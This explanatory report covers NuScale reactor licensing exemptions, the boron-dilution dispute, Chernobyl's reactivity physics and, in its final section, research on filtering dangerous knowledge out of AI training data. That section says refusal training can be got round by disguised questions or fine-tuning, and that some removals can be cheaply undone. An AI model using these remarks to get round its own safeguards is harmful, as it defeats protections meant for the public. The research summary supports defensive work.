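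In an accident, five valves can open between the reactor vessel and the containment. Three let steam out at the top. The steam condenses on the cold containment wall, and the other two valves let the water back in. One valve of each kind is enough to cool the core, according to *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor* (2020), by the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. US law requires this committee of experts to review reactor applications independently of the NRC's staff.

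### Electric power and backup equipment

US rules require a nuclear plant to have both grid power and its own power supply, so that it can cool the core if either fails. The plant's own supply is normally safety-grade, meaning it meets the standards for equipment that the safety analysis relies on.

The NRC may exempt a plant from a rule if the exemption poses no undue risk and special circumstances apply, such as when the plant can achieve the rule's underlying purpose without complying. The power rule is meant to keep safety systems working. NuScale argued that its safety systems do not need electricity, since the emergency valves open when the power fails. The NRC agreed, subject to conditions, and the advisory committee noted that NuScale's would be the first US plant licensed without safety-grade power.

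NRC staff came to the same conclusion about a larger NuScale design in 2025, but they still considered its electrical equipment. *Electric Power*, a chapter of their safety evaluation, discusses a direct-current system that helps keep the fuel within its design limits. The staff accepted this system as non-safety equipment because it would have extra quality requirements and controls on its availability.

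The same question had come up with the AP600 in the 1990s. Its safety analysis relied on the passive systems, so its diesel generators and ordinary cooling pumps did not have to be safety-grade. But nobody had experience of running systems driven by such weak forces in a power plant, so NRC staff regarded the active equipment as important backup. Under a policy called the regulatory treatment of non-safety systems, Westinghouse had to recalculate the plant's risk without counting the active equipment, and to consider how uncertain the passive systems' performance was. Active equipment that proved important had to meet reliability and availability controls, but not the full safety-grade standards.

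The NRC gave the AP600's passive systems credit in the safety analysis and relaxed the standards for the backup equipment, but it did not let the operator neglect that equipment.

### Operators and a leak test

The usual staffing rule requires a licensed operator at the controls of each fuelled reactor and does not cover more than two reactors run from one control room. NuScale proposed six licensed operators for up to 12 modules. The NRC accepted the company's technical justification and said the design needs fewer staff because it performs safety functions in new ways. It wrote the new staffing levels into the certification, so later applicants do not need an exemption.

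Reactor owners must also test the whole containment for leaks, before the plant starts and periodically afterwards, by pressurising the building and measuring how much escapes. NuScale asked to skip this test because its containment is a steel pressure vessel, not a large building. Before the vessel enters service, the manufacturer fills it with water at design pressure, and no visible leakage is acceptable. Inspectors can also examine the entire vessel, inside and out, which would reveal damage from ageing.

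The NRC granted the exemption because it accepted that pressure test and those inspections as substitute evidence. NuScale must still carry out separate leak tests at every refuelling on the valves and on the places where pipes and cables pass through the wall.

### A reactor that could restart

Safety rules require a reactor to shut down with a margin in case a control rod sticks, so analysts assume that the most effective rod stays out of the core. NuScale found that with one rod stuck, its core could restart by itself near the end of a fuel cycle, when the water contains little boron.

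According to the advisory committee, the rod would have to stay stuck for at least 24 to 48 hours. The core would also have to be cold, and xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, would need 24 to 36 hours to decay. Operators would have time to free the rod or add boron.

The NRC granted an exemption because the restarted core would stay below 10% of full power, and the passive cooling could remove that much heat without the fuel exceeding its limits. The committee estimated that the core would reach no more than 2% of full power, or about 3 megawatts of heat.

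NuScale (2020) argued that assuming a stuck rod was unusually harsh on a small core. One stuck rod is about 6% of the 16 in a NuScale module, compared with about 2% of the 53 in the AP1000.

Most committee members found the low risk acceptable. Some thought NuScale should have strengthened the design instead of relying on an exemption. All agreed that a restart was undesirable and that the exemption "should not become a precedent for future designs".

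The NRC also relaxed a requirement for one active component, the block valve on each emergency cooling valve. The block valve holds the cooling valve shut while the reactor is at high pressure, because opening it too early could damage the fuel. Safety analyses normally assume that any single active component may fail, but in 2019 the NRC's commissioners told staff not to assume that a block valve would fail to close. They cited the agency's safety goals and its policy of taking risk into account.

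The block valve was new, active and important to safety, so the passive systems around it do not explain this decision. NuScale had to modify the valves after tests under section 50.43(e), and any future plant must qualify them before installation and keep testing them in service.

### How large an emergency zone has to be

An emergency planning zone is the area around a plant where authorities prepare to protect people from a radioactive release. For existing US power plants, the main zone has a 10-mile radius and covers about 314 square miles. The radius comes from a 1978 document based on large reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *US regulator approves methodology for SMR emergency planning*.

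In October 2022 the advisory committee agreed with NRC staff that NuScale could use its own method to calculate the size of the emergency planning zone. The method accounts for earthquakes and accidents in several modules, and the resulting zone has to give the public the same protection as the 10-mile zone. NuScale said the zone could end at the site boundary at many potential sites, but acknowledged that the approval covered only its own design.

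A year later the NRC gave small and other new reactors a general alternative to the 10-mile zone. The NRC's *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023) lists credit for passive systems, slower accidents and smaller releases among the new rule's aims. Conventional water-cooled reactors above 1,000 megawatts of heat cannot use the alternative.

The new rule, section 50.160, determines the zone by means of a dose test in section 50.33(g)(2). The zone covers the area where both of these conditions hold:

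- The projected public dose exceeds 10 millisieverts (1 rem) over 96 hours. This is roughly what an American receives from natural radiation in three years.
- People would need prompt protective measures planned in advance.

The applicant must consider how likely each accident is, how much radioactive material would escape and when, and the weather.

Suppose the calculated dose falls to 10 millisieverts 300 metres from a reactor. The emergency planning zone can end at the site boundary if that is 400 metres away, but may have to extend 50 metres past it if the boundary is at 250 metres. The same reactor can therefore get different relief at different sites. A small reactor with active cooling could also pass the test if its releases were small enough, and a passive one could fail it.

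An operator has fewer emergency planning duties if its emergency planning zone ends at the site boundary. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Emergency preparedness for small modular reactors, non-light-water reactors*, operators with larger zones must make arrangements with outside authorities, estimate evacuation times and plan how to notify the public. Every operator using the rule must still run drills, be able to measure a radioactive release, consider hazards from nearby facilities and plan how to keep contaminated food and water from reaching people.

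### Three issues left open

When a company applies to build a plant with an NRC-certified design, opponents generally cannot reopen issues the NRC resolved during certification. The NRC excluded three NuScale issues from this protection because it did not have enough information.

One unresolved issue in NuScale's design concerned the walls that shield workers from radiation. NuScale had calculated doses as if the walls were solid, although large pipes and ducts pass through them. Another concerned the equipment that checks whether gases in the containment could burn after an accident. The NRC could not tell how much radioactive gas might leak from this equipment, or whether a worker could safely reach the valve that would stop the leak.

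The third issue was in the steam generators, where water boils inside long coiled tubes. The flow in such tubes can surge forwards and backwards, an effect called density wave oscillation. NuScale put a flow restrictor at the entrance to each tube, but weakened its description of what the restrictors would do as the review went on:

| Version of the application | What the restrictors were to do |
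|---|---|
| October 2018 | Ensure stable flow and preclude the oscillations |
| August 2019 | Reduce the oscillations to acceptable limits |
| June 2020 | Reduce the potential for the oscillations |

NRC staff had relied on the first two versions in parts of their evaluation. They then found that NuScale had tested its restrictor designs only with water flowing forwards, without oscillation or reverse flow. The application also described the company's computer code as validated for these oscillations, but the section it cited for details described no such validation.

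A broken restrictor could damage several tubes, disrupt the natural circulation inside the module and interfere with both of its passive cooling systems. A problem in ordinary steam equipment could therefore affect the features that had justified NuScale's exemptions. Some committee members wanted NuScale to finish this work before certification, but the NRC left it to the first company that applied to build a plant.

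An AI developer could leave a similar gap by testing a model only with ordinary questions if attackers would be able to fine-tune it.

### How diluted water could collect beside the core

During the NuScale review, the advisory committee became concerned that passive cooling could separate the neutron-absorbing boron from much of the water:

1. After the emergency valves open, the core boils water. The steam carries away very little boron, so most of the boron stays in and just above the core.
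2. The steam condenses on cold surfaces into nearly pure water, which collects in the containment and the downcomer.
3. The core still has plenty of boron and remains shut down, as long as the diluted water stays outside it.
4. Operators eventually add water to return the module to a normal shutdown state. This may push the diluted water into the core.
5. If the diluted water arrives quickly and does not mix with the water already there, the chain reaction may restart and damage the fuel.

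The cooling can therefore work exactly as designed and still leave the reactor in a state where an ordinary recovery step is dangerous.

In 2020 NuScale added holes to the riser so that water containing boron could flow into the downcomer, and changed the conditions that trigger the emergency valves. The advisory committee agreed that these changes solved the problem for the period before the valves open. After they open, the water level can fall below the holes. In some accidents, the water in the downcomer could then lose enough boron within a few hours to restart the core. Operators would have no instrument for locating the boron.

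The committee had earlier said it could not reach a final conclusion on the design's safety until NuScale resolved the issue. In NRC's *NuScale Area of Focus* (2020), the staff only acknowledged this view. The committee nevertheless recommended certification that July and asked for a stronger technical basis for the recovery procedures before anyone received a licence to build a plant.

### The disagreement over operator error

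One NRC engineer formally refused to agree with the staff's conclusion. *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation Boron Dilution Events* (Lu, 2020) examined three systems that operators might use to add water. In a preliminary calculation, cold water sprayed into the top of the reactor vessel condensed steam and drew diluted water up from below, replacing all the water in the core in less than a minute. Flooding the containment did the same in about 15 minutes. Lu expected such a surge to damage the core even with every control rod inserted.

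Lu traced the problem to NuScale's phenomena identification and ranking table, the kind of list Westinghouse used to decide which AP600 tests applied to the AP1000. NuScale did not give the diluted water enough attention in its table, so later analyses missed it too.

Lu also estimated how often such an accident would happen. The emergency valves would open at least once in 1,000 years, diluted water would be a serious danger for about a third of the fuel cycle, and operators would make the error between once in 1,000 times and once in 100. The lowest estimate is:

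0.001 a year × 0.33 × 0.001 = 0.00000033 a year

This is about one accident in 3 million years. Lu's highest estimate was about one in 30,000 years, which implies that the valves open about once a century. Both figures meet the NRC's general goal of no more than one core-damage accident in 10,000 years, but Lu considered the risk unacceptable and called for further design changes, such as a passive system for adding boron.

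Lu's supervisor rejected the dissent point by point in NRC's *Supervisor's evaluation*. The supervisor accepted that NuScale had identified the problem late but disagreed with Lu on two main questions.

The first question was whether the analysis of design-basis accidents should include the operator mistakenly adding water when it was unsafe. The supervisor said it should not, because adding water would take several deliberate steps and proper procedures would not allow it in those conditions. The staff considered such errors separately when they assessed the plant's overall risk.

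The second was how well the water would mix. Lu calculated that if 5% of the returning water lacked boron, the core could restart in about 20 hours with all its control rods inserted and without operator action. The supervisor cited tests in which boiling water mixed well, and NRC researchers expected currents inside the module to mix the water too. The researchers found one sequence that might cause a severe surge, but only if a pipe broke, the control rods failed to insert, the emergency valves failed to open, and water was then mistakenly injected at a high rate.

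The supervisor added that the NRC should not prescribe one particular design change when a company has several ways to meet the rules.

The debate continued after the NRC finished its technical review in August 2020. *Boron Dilution Events in the NuScale Power Module* (March-Leuba, 2020) described three recovery scenarios that NuScale had not fully analysed. March-Leuba, a member of the advisory committee, thought it reasonable to wait until the rest of the plant was designed, but said nobody should receive a licence before the NRC had reviewed the risk. In November the committee disagreed with three of the staff's responses and postponed the issue to a future licence application (NRC Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, *ACRS Review of Staff Response to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, 2020).

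NuScale spokesperson Diane Hughes said the low boron figures came from an extremely conservative analysis of highly improbable events. She said further analysis by NuScale and the NRC had shown operators could recover the plant safely.

### The critics and the regulator's answer

Edwin Lyman, director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, said in Greentech Media's *NuScale Faces Questions on Nuclear Reactor Safety and Financing Its First Project* that the boron problem cast doubt on a major selling point, the claim that the reactor could shut down without operators. He thought this undermined NuScale's argument that passive safety justified exemptions from other protections, including the 10-mile emergency zone and a security force to prevent sabotage. He objected that "nuclear safety is not just design" but a whole set of measures.

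One argument for defence in depth is that an evacuation plan still protects people if the analysis of a passive feature turns out to be wrong. That protection is lost if the NRC has allowed the operator to go without one.

The NRC maintains that it has relaxed requirements without giving up protection. Its 2023 emergency rule still requires operators to provide reasonable assurance that they can protect the public. When it certified NuScale, the NRC also concluded that the fuel would remain under water. Without operator action, the core would stay shut down in the early and middle parts of the fuel cycle, and the stuck-rod exemption covered a possible restart near the end. An operator error during recovery was unlikely to damage the core. The NRC therefore treated the boron issue as resolved, even though its advisory committee had wanted more analysis.

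The dose test answers part of Lyman's objection because an operator must calculate the consequences of an accident, not just have passive equipment. The test does not help if the calculation leaves out an important accident, as Lu believed had happened with the boron.

### What the 2025 approval settled

NuScale then redesigned the module to produce 77 megawatts of electricity, with up to six modules in a plant. The NRC approved this version in May 2025. The company dealt with several of the earlier problems by changing the equipment, as the advisory committee explains in its *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale US460 Small Modular Reactor* (2025).

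NuScale added more holes to the riser at several heights and put baskets of boron in the containment. After the emergency valves open, the boron dissolves in the water returning to the core. This is a passive way of adding boron, as Lu had suggested five years earlier. NuScale also no longer needed the stuck-rod exemption that the committee had not wanted to become a precedent.

The calculated margin against a restart was still small. NRC staff checked NuScale's calculations with detailed simulations of the flow and concluded that the water would mix well enough. The committee considered its concerns resolved, but asked NuScale to work out how conservative its assumptions were. The committee also wanted operators to demonstrate a sufficient margin each time they refuelled the core.

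NuScale installed a catalytic device that keeps the oxygen level in the containment too low for combustion. It works without power and removes the need for the monitoring equipment that might have leaked. NuScale's further tests also resolved the committee's concerns about whether the emergency valves would open.

The oscillations in NuScale's steam generators may still occur during start-up and at low power, and slowly damage the tubes. Operators will track how long the plant spends in these conditions, keep the total below a set limit and inspect the tubes. The committee accepted this plan but expected the first module to provide further evidence that it works. NuScale had earlier claimed that the design ruled out this hazard, but came to rely on operators to manage it.

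The 2025 approval is less final than a certification. NRC (2025) explains that the design meets the applicable safety requirements, but a company must apply separately to build and operate a plant. Power Magazine notes that the NRC can revisit issues at that stage. The exemption from the power rule also depends on the design's details. NRC staff said it would be justified for a future applicant, who would have to justify it again after any relevant change.

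Other companies are now asking for similar relief. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned in *Lessons Learned from ACRS Reviews of New Reactor Applications* (2026) that some applicants were changing or deleting basic design criteria without enough technical justification, which could weaken defence in depth. It said that new safety features still needed to be confirmed by experiment, which was sometimes possible only when the first plant started up.

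## How can an inherent property become dangerous in another operating state?

NuScale's first core could restart after a shutdown if one control rod was stuck, but only once the core was cold and near the end of its fuel cycle. One cause was a property that normally makes water-cooled reactors safer. Their chain reaction slows as the water warms, so it speeds up as the water cools. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had a worse problem, because boiling slowed the chain reaction when the fuel was new but accelerated it when the fuel was old.

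### Reactivity and feedback

If 1,000 atoms split and their neutrons go on to split another 1,000, a reactor's power stays constant. Engineers call the ratio between one generation of splits and the last the multiplication factor, k. Reactivity measures how far k is from 1:

reactivity = (k − 1) ÷ k

If 1,000 splits lead to 1,005, k is 1.005 and the reactivity is about 0.005. Power rises when reactivity is positive and falls when it is negative.

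Most neutrons appear the instant an atom splits, but a small fraction, written β, come from fission products seconds or even a minute later. When reactivity is positive but well below β, the chain reaction can't grow without these delayed neutrons, so power rises slowly enough for control systems to respond. Above β, the reaction can grow without them, and power may multiply many times within a second. Engineers therefore often measure reactivity in units of β.

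A feedback coefficient measures how much reactivity changes when another quantity changes. The temperature coefficient gives the change per degree, and the void coefficient gives the change for each percentage point of the coolant's volume that turns to steam. The power coefficient combines all the effects of a change in power on reactivity. A negative power coefficient opposes a rise in power, while a positive one reinforces it.

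### When cooling a reactor adds power

In a pressurised water reactor, the water cools the fuel and also slows the neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium much more easily. Warmer water is less dense, so it slows fewer neutrons and the power falls without any pump, signal or operator.

The same property works in the opposite direction if a steam pipe breaks. The reactor's water normally heats a separate supply of water in steam generators, producing steam for the turbine. When the steam rushes out through the break, the water left in the steam generator boils violently and quickly cools the reactor's water. As the reactor's water cools, it becomes denser and slows more neutrons.

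Suppose the temperature coefficient is −0.0004 per °C:

- If the water warms by 10°C, reactivity changes by 10 × −0.0004 = −0.004.
- If the water cools by 50°C, reactivity changes by −50 × −0.0004 = +0.02.

The control rods have to outweigh that +0.02. If they supply −0.05, the reactor stays shut down with 0.03 to spare, but if they supply only −0.015, the chain reaction can restart.

A more strongly negative coefficient therefore protects better against overheating but worse against overcooling. The coefficient is most negative late in the fuel cycle, when the water contains little boron. Earlier in the cycle, warming water carries some boron out of the core as it expands, which partly offsets the reduced slowing of neutrons. US plants have an operating limit on how negative the coefficient may become at the end of a cycle, and the Combustion Engineering Owners Group's *Analysis of Moderator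 Temperature Coefficients in Support of a Change* (2000) was written to support changing that limit.

Because of the overcooling problem, this coefficient does not meet the IAEA's strict definition of an inherent safety characteristic. An analyst can still count it as a safeguard in an overheating accident but must treat it as a danger in an overcooling one.

### Why boiling speeds up an RBMK

Chernobyl's reactors were a Soviet type called the RBMK, in which water flows up through about 1,660 fuel channels in a stack of graphite and boils on the way. The graphite slows neutrons, while the water mainly absorbs them. When water turns to steam, it absorbs fewer neutrons but the graphite still slows them, so more reach the fuel.

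The void coefficient changed from negative to positive as the reactor operated. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, gives a value of −0.00013 per percentage point of steam with fresh fuel and between +0.00020 and +0.00025 after long operation. At the highest figure, losing all the water would add 100 × 0.00025 = 0.025 to the reactivity, or about 5β.

Fuel use was one reason for the change. A new core has more fuel than it needs, so operators put in about 240 fixed absorbers to soak up neutrons. As the fuel burned up, they removed the absorbers to get more energy from it. Measurements at three reactors, starting in 1973, showed the result:

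| Reactor | Void coefficient with many fixed absorbers | Void coefficient with few |
|---|---:|---:|
| Leningrad 1 | −0.22β (211 absorbers) | +5.1β (32) |
| Chernobyl 1 | −0.16β (215) | +4.9β (39) |
| Chernobyl 2 | −0.38β (179) | +5.3β (40) |

Solid absorbers and water both absorb neutrons in a reactor core. If the core has many solid absorbers, they absorb many of the neutrons that the water would have absorbed had it not boiled away. With few solid absorbers, the water absorbs a larger share, so losing it frees more neutrons.

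Control rods are solid absorbers too, so withdrawing them had the same effect. Operators tracked this with the operating reactivity margin, which was roughly the absorption still in the core, measured in equivalent fully inserted rods. At full power the margin was supposed to be at least 26 to 30 rods, and operators had to shut the reactor down if it fell to 15.

Power mattered as well. When power rises, hotter fuel lowers reactivity, while extra steam raises it. Suppose that another 100 megawatts warms the fuel by 15°C in either state, but adds only 0.5 percentage points of steam at high power and 5 points at low power, where the water contains hardly any steam to begin with. With the coefficients that INSAG-7 gives for normal operation, the sums are:

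| | High power | Low power |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hotter fuel | 15 × −0.000012 = −0.00018 | 15 × −0.000012 = −0.00018 |
| More steam | 0.5 × 0.0002 = +0.00010 | 5 × 0.0002 = +0.00100 |
| Total | −0.00008 | +0.00082 |

According to the IAEA, the RBMK reactor's power coefficient stayed negative in normal operation but was positive at the time of the Chernobyl accident. The reactor would therefore amplify a rise in power that it would normally resist. The findings of a Soviet commission, reprinted in INSAG-7, also cite measurements above half power in which the power coefficient was slightly positive once the void coefficient had reached +5β.

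The designers calculated that losing the water would add about 2β of reactivity at first, but that reactivity would then turn negative and stop the chain reaction. They therefore did not consider how to shut the reactor down after a leak. Later calculations showed that losing the water would add 5β and that the reactor would not shut itself down. The commission found no calculations or measurements of the void coefficient below half power, and no rule against running the reactor at those power levels.

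### Four unusual conditions on one night

On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl's unit 4 were testing whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. They had planned to run the reactor at a thermal power of at least 700 megawatts, but power unexpectedly fell to about 30. They could raise it only to 200 because xenon, which absorbs neutrons, was building up in the core. To compensate, they withdrew more control rods.

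| Condition | Normal operation | Just before the test |
|---|---:|---:|
| Heat output | 3,200 MW | 200 MW |
| Reactivity margin | 26 to 30 rods | About 8 rods |
| Main pumps running | 6 | 8 |
| Incoming water, below boiling point | About 14°C | About 3°C |

The core also contained just one fixed absorber. The high flow left very little steam in the core, and the incoming water was almost boiling, so a small rise in power could produce a lot of steam. As Nuclear Engineering International explains, that steam would have an unusually large effect because most of the other absorbers were out of the core.

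The test began at 1:23:04. Four of the eight pumps slowed, and the flow fell by 10% to 15% over about 35 seconds. The instruments recorded no rise in power. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons the commission could not establish.

Each of the main control rods had a length of graphite hanging below its absorbing section. When the rod was out, the graphite kept water from filling the space, which made the rod more effective when it went back in. But the graphite was shorter than the core, and a fully withdrawn rod left 1.25 metres of water beneath the graphite. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so reactivity there increased.

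The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in. Calculations after the accident showed how much their first few seconds depended on the reactivity margin:

- With a margin of about 30 rods, they reduced reactivity strongly.
- With 15 rods, they reduced it by less than β in the first six seconds.
- With 7 rods, they increased it for the first eight seconds.

Three seconds after the operator pressed the button, alarms showed that power was too high and rising too fast. The extra heat made steam, which added reactivity. Fuel channels burst, the reactor's cover lifted and the rods jammed about halfway down.

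The details are still uncertain. Three Soviet computer models produced surges ranging from 3.5 to about 80 times the starting power, and none reproduced the alarms at three seconds. The advisory group thought the rods were probably decisive, but said a pump failure or a burst channel could have caused much the same accident. It considered the exact trigger less important than the reactor's weaknesses.

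### How the blame shifted

The group's first report, INSAG-1, published in September 1986, relied on Soviet experts, who blamed an extremely improbable combination of rule violations by the operators and did not mention the defect in the rods. Western analysts suggested the defect as a cause after they failed to reproduce the surge from steam alone, and Soviet experts acknowledged it in 1987.

INSAG-7 withdrew several of the charges against the operators. No rule had prohibited running below 700 megawatts or using all eight pumps, although the flow through some pumps exceeded its limit. The operators had also blocked an automatic shutdown linked to the turbines, as the procedures required at low power.

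The operators had broken the rule on the reactivity margin, but they understood the margin as a way to keep power evenly spread through the core. Nobody had told them that the emergency shutdown depended on it. They probably did not know its value either, since the computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to do so.

The IAEA report still calls critical actions by the operators "most ill judged", above all the decision to change the test on the spot when they could not reach the planned power. But it puts more weight on the design and the Soviet regulatory system.

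The commission gave a strong reason for doing so. A reactor at full power with an acceptable margin of 26 rods might cut its power automatically after a fault. About an hour later, at 200 to 300 megawatts, xenon could have brought the margin below 15 rods without anyone breaking a rule. Shutting down the reactor then could have caused a similar accident.

Engineers had already seen the rod defect in tests in late 1983, while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's unit 4 itself. The chief designer told other plants that no more than 150 of the 211 rods should be fully withdrawn, but this never became a rule. According to INSAG-7, people apparently widely believed that the conditions in which the defect mattered would never occur.

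### What the repairs changed

After the accident, the Soviet authorities made changes to the remaining RBMKs:

| | In 1986 | After the changes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed absorbers | 1 in unit 4 | 80 to 90 |
| Uranium-235 in the fuel | 2% | 2.4% |
| Normal reactivity margin | 26 to 30 rods | 43 to 48 rods |
| Margin requiring shutdown | 15 rods | 30 rods |
| Time to insert the rods | 18 seconds | 12 seconds |
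| Minimum power for steady running | None | 700 MW |

Slow neutrons split uranium-235 easily, so fuel richer in it can sustain a chain reaction with more absorbers in the core. Using less graphite would also have reduced the void coefficient, according to *Post-Chernobyl changes* (Bastien, 2000).

The absorbers and the larger margin cut the void coefficient to about +1β, and richer fuel was meant to lower it further. Encyclopedia.pub gives 4.7β before the accident and 0.7β after the changes. At 0.7β, losing all the water would no longer by itself make the chain reaction grow on prompt neutrons alone.

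New control rods had longer absorbing sections and left no column of water at the bottom of the core. Each reactor also received 24 fast rods that remove more than 2β of reactivity in under 2.5 seconds. Engineers tested these at full scale at Ignalina and Leningrad.

These changes added better active protection and reduced the hazard, but did not eliminate it, because the coefficient is still positive. The advisory group warned that the benefit of richer fuel would last only if operators did not use it to keep fuel in the reactor for longer, because plutonium would build up and raise the coefficient again.

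### Stating where a safety claim holds

Boiling reduced reactivity in a new RBMK core but not in an old one. A useful claim of inherent safety therefore has to specify the hazard and the operating states in which the protection works. For an RBMK, that means giving limits for fuel burnup, absorbers, inserted rods, power and water temperature. AI developers face a similar problem, because a model that lacks a dangerous ability on its own may gain it when given tools or documents.

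Criterion 11 in the American Code of Federal Regulations requires a reactor's prompt natural feedback to counter a rapid rise in reactivity "in the power operating range". Much depends on where that range begins, since the RBMK looked much better above half power than below it. NRC reviewers separately examine what happens if control rods are withdrawn by mistake at low power or before the chain reaction has started.

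Under the broader Soviet rule, the power coefficient should preferably not be positive in any operating state. If it was positive, designers had to prove the reactor safe in steady operation, during changes and in emergencies. The commission concluded that the designers had not done this and that the regulators had approved the design anyway.

Tests also have to cover combinations of conditions. If power, rods, fuel burnup and water temperature can each be normal or unusual, there are 16 combinations. An engineer who starts with all four normal and changes one at a time tests only five, and misses the one in which all four are unusual, as they were at Chernobyl. In the current US rules, eCFR's *§ 53.440 Design requirements* requires a demonstration to consider both interdependent effects and the range of conditions.

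Nobody can safely run a full-size reactor in its most dangerous state. Designers have to measure as close to that state as they safely can, then use calculations that agree with those measurements to predict how the reactor would behave beyond them. Soviet designers had no suitable three-dimensional models of the RBMK until shortly before the accident.

When a protection works only within certain limits, something has to keep the reactor within them. The RBMK's minimum margin was a written instruction, and no alarm or automatic shutdown enforced it. More than four years after the accident, representatives of the Kurchatov Institute, which had been responsible for the reactor's physics, concluded that safety could not be based on instructions. They said the reactor must shut down automatically if an important measurement goes outside its limits.

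## How are dangerous capabilities built out of AI models, and how well does it work?

Most AI developers rely on training a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, a safeguard similar to a written instruction. The knowledge stays in the weights, and people can often reach it by disguising the question or fine-tuning the model again. Unlearning goes further and changes a trained model to suppress or remove something it has learned, but more fine-tuning usually reverses that too.

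Developers can also act before the model learns the subject. They can filter it out of the training data, confine it to a few parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that they later delete, or build a narrow model that never handles that kind of information. These methods can make a model much worse at the chosen subject with little loss elsewhere. The removal usually lasts longer than unlearning, but in one set of tests, undoing the removal cost less than $80 in computing.

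### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered biology out of language models in four steps:

1. They chose a subject and a way to measure it. To avoid working with real weapons information, they used harmless biology close to it, which they call proxy knowledge. Experts had already written a public multiple-choice test on it.
2. They compiled a list of terms common in documents on the subject and searched every training document for them. Documents with fewer than two listed terms, about 92% of the total, went straight through.
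3. They ran the other documents through a classifier, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled examples. It estimated how likely each document was to contain proxy knowledge, and they removed those above a threshold.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on what was left, repeating a little of the text so that it saw as much as an unfiltered model.

The classifier used 0.83% of the computing needed to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a stronger filter that skipped the third step and removed every document the word list had caught. This removed between 8% and 9.5% of the collection, depending on the stage of training.

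Every filter makes two kinds of mistake. According to Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the documents it should, but only 44% of the documents it flags belong to the subject. Suppose a collection has a million documents, of which 10,000 are on the subject:

- The classifier catches 9,800 of them and misses 200.
- It flags 9,800 ÷ 0.44, or about 22,300 documents in all, so the developer also loses about 12,500 harmless ones.

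The 200 missed documents may matter more in a larger model. Shilov and colleagues cite research in which the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If that also holds for dangerous knowledge, a developer with a larger training set needs a more accurate filter to get the same protection.

A classifier's score on test documents is a poor guide to how well it will filter training data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) compared six ways of detecting material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A large model, prompted with a description of what to look for, scored best on test documents. But when they combined it with a smaller classifier to filter training data, the resulting model answered harmful questions slightly better than one trained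 on unfiltered data. The test documents were synthetic, and Chen and colleagues suspect that they differed too much from real ones.

Removing whole documents is also crude, because a news article about farming may mention a disease in only one sentence. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead filtered individual tokens, which are often words or parts of words. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In one version, the model could still read the medical tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced the model's ability in biology less than filtering documents did.

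### What the filtered models lost

Chen and colleagues tested their models on multiple-choice questions about weapons, where guessing would get 25% right. The unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%, or about three fewer correct answers in every 100. The researchers describe this as a 33% reduction, because the lead over guessing fell from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8. The unfiltered model did not do much better than guessing, so the test could not show a large drop. Scores for general knowledge, science, prose and code did not fall significantly.

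O'Brien and colleagues found a clearer effect. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, which was enough for the unfiltered model to answer half the questions on the public biology test correctly. That score overstates what the model knew, since always picking the longest answer would score 46%. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a harder version of the test, in which the model rates each answer separately and cannot compare them.

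On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They also did much worse than the unfiltered model on the ordinary multiple-choice questions, although circuit breaking lowered those scores slightly further. Circuit breaking is a safeguard, added after training, that scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes text on the unwanted subject. O'Brien and colleagues saw no drop in the filtered models' scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

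The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, hoping this would work better than leaving them ignorant. It did not, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the test. The researchers suspect the false documents still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

Rathi and Radford found that after token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering brought scores on two medical exams down to around chance. But when the models had to write their own answers to health questions, token filtering made those answers at least ten times less likely to be correct, while document filtering had a milder effect.

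Filtering made more difference in larger models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that small models improve at virology mostly by learning how sentences work, which they can learn from any text, while larger models have already learned that and need facts found only in virology documents to improve further. Filtering experiments on small models may therefore understate the effect on large ones, at least for subjects that a model cannot work out from other material.

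Some behaviour seems harder to filter out than facts. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data, and O'Brien and colleagues found that the resulting models were not consistently harder to turn toxic again. They suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, whereas rudeness or compliance doesn't depend on any particular knowledge. If so, filtering works much better for removing knowledge of a subject like virology than for preventing a tendency like deception.

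A model may still need to recognise a subject that was filtered from its training data so that it can refuse to discuss it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents had trouble telling the two kinds apart and refused both at similar rates.

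### Putting the knowledge where it can be deleted

A model trained on filtered data lacks the same knowledge for every user, so a developer who wants to offer virology to vetted laboratories but not to the public would have to train two models. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls this prohibitively expensive for the largest systems. Knowledge localisation is a cheaper method that trains one model so that its knowledge of a subject is concentrated in a few parameters, which the developer can keep for the laboratories or delete for the public.

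The gradient is the signal that determines how much training adjusts each weight. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to control where it goes, by multiplying it by a number that depends on the text, usually 1 or 0. Suppose two weights are each due to change by 0.002 after the model reads a virology article:
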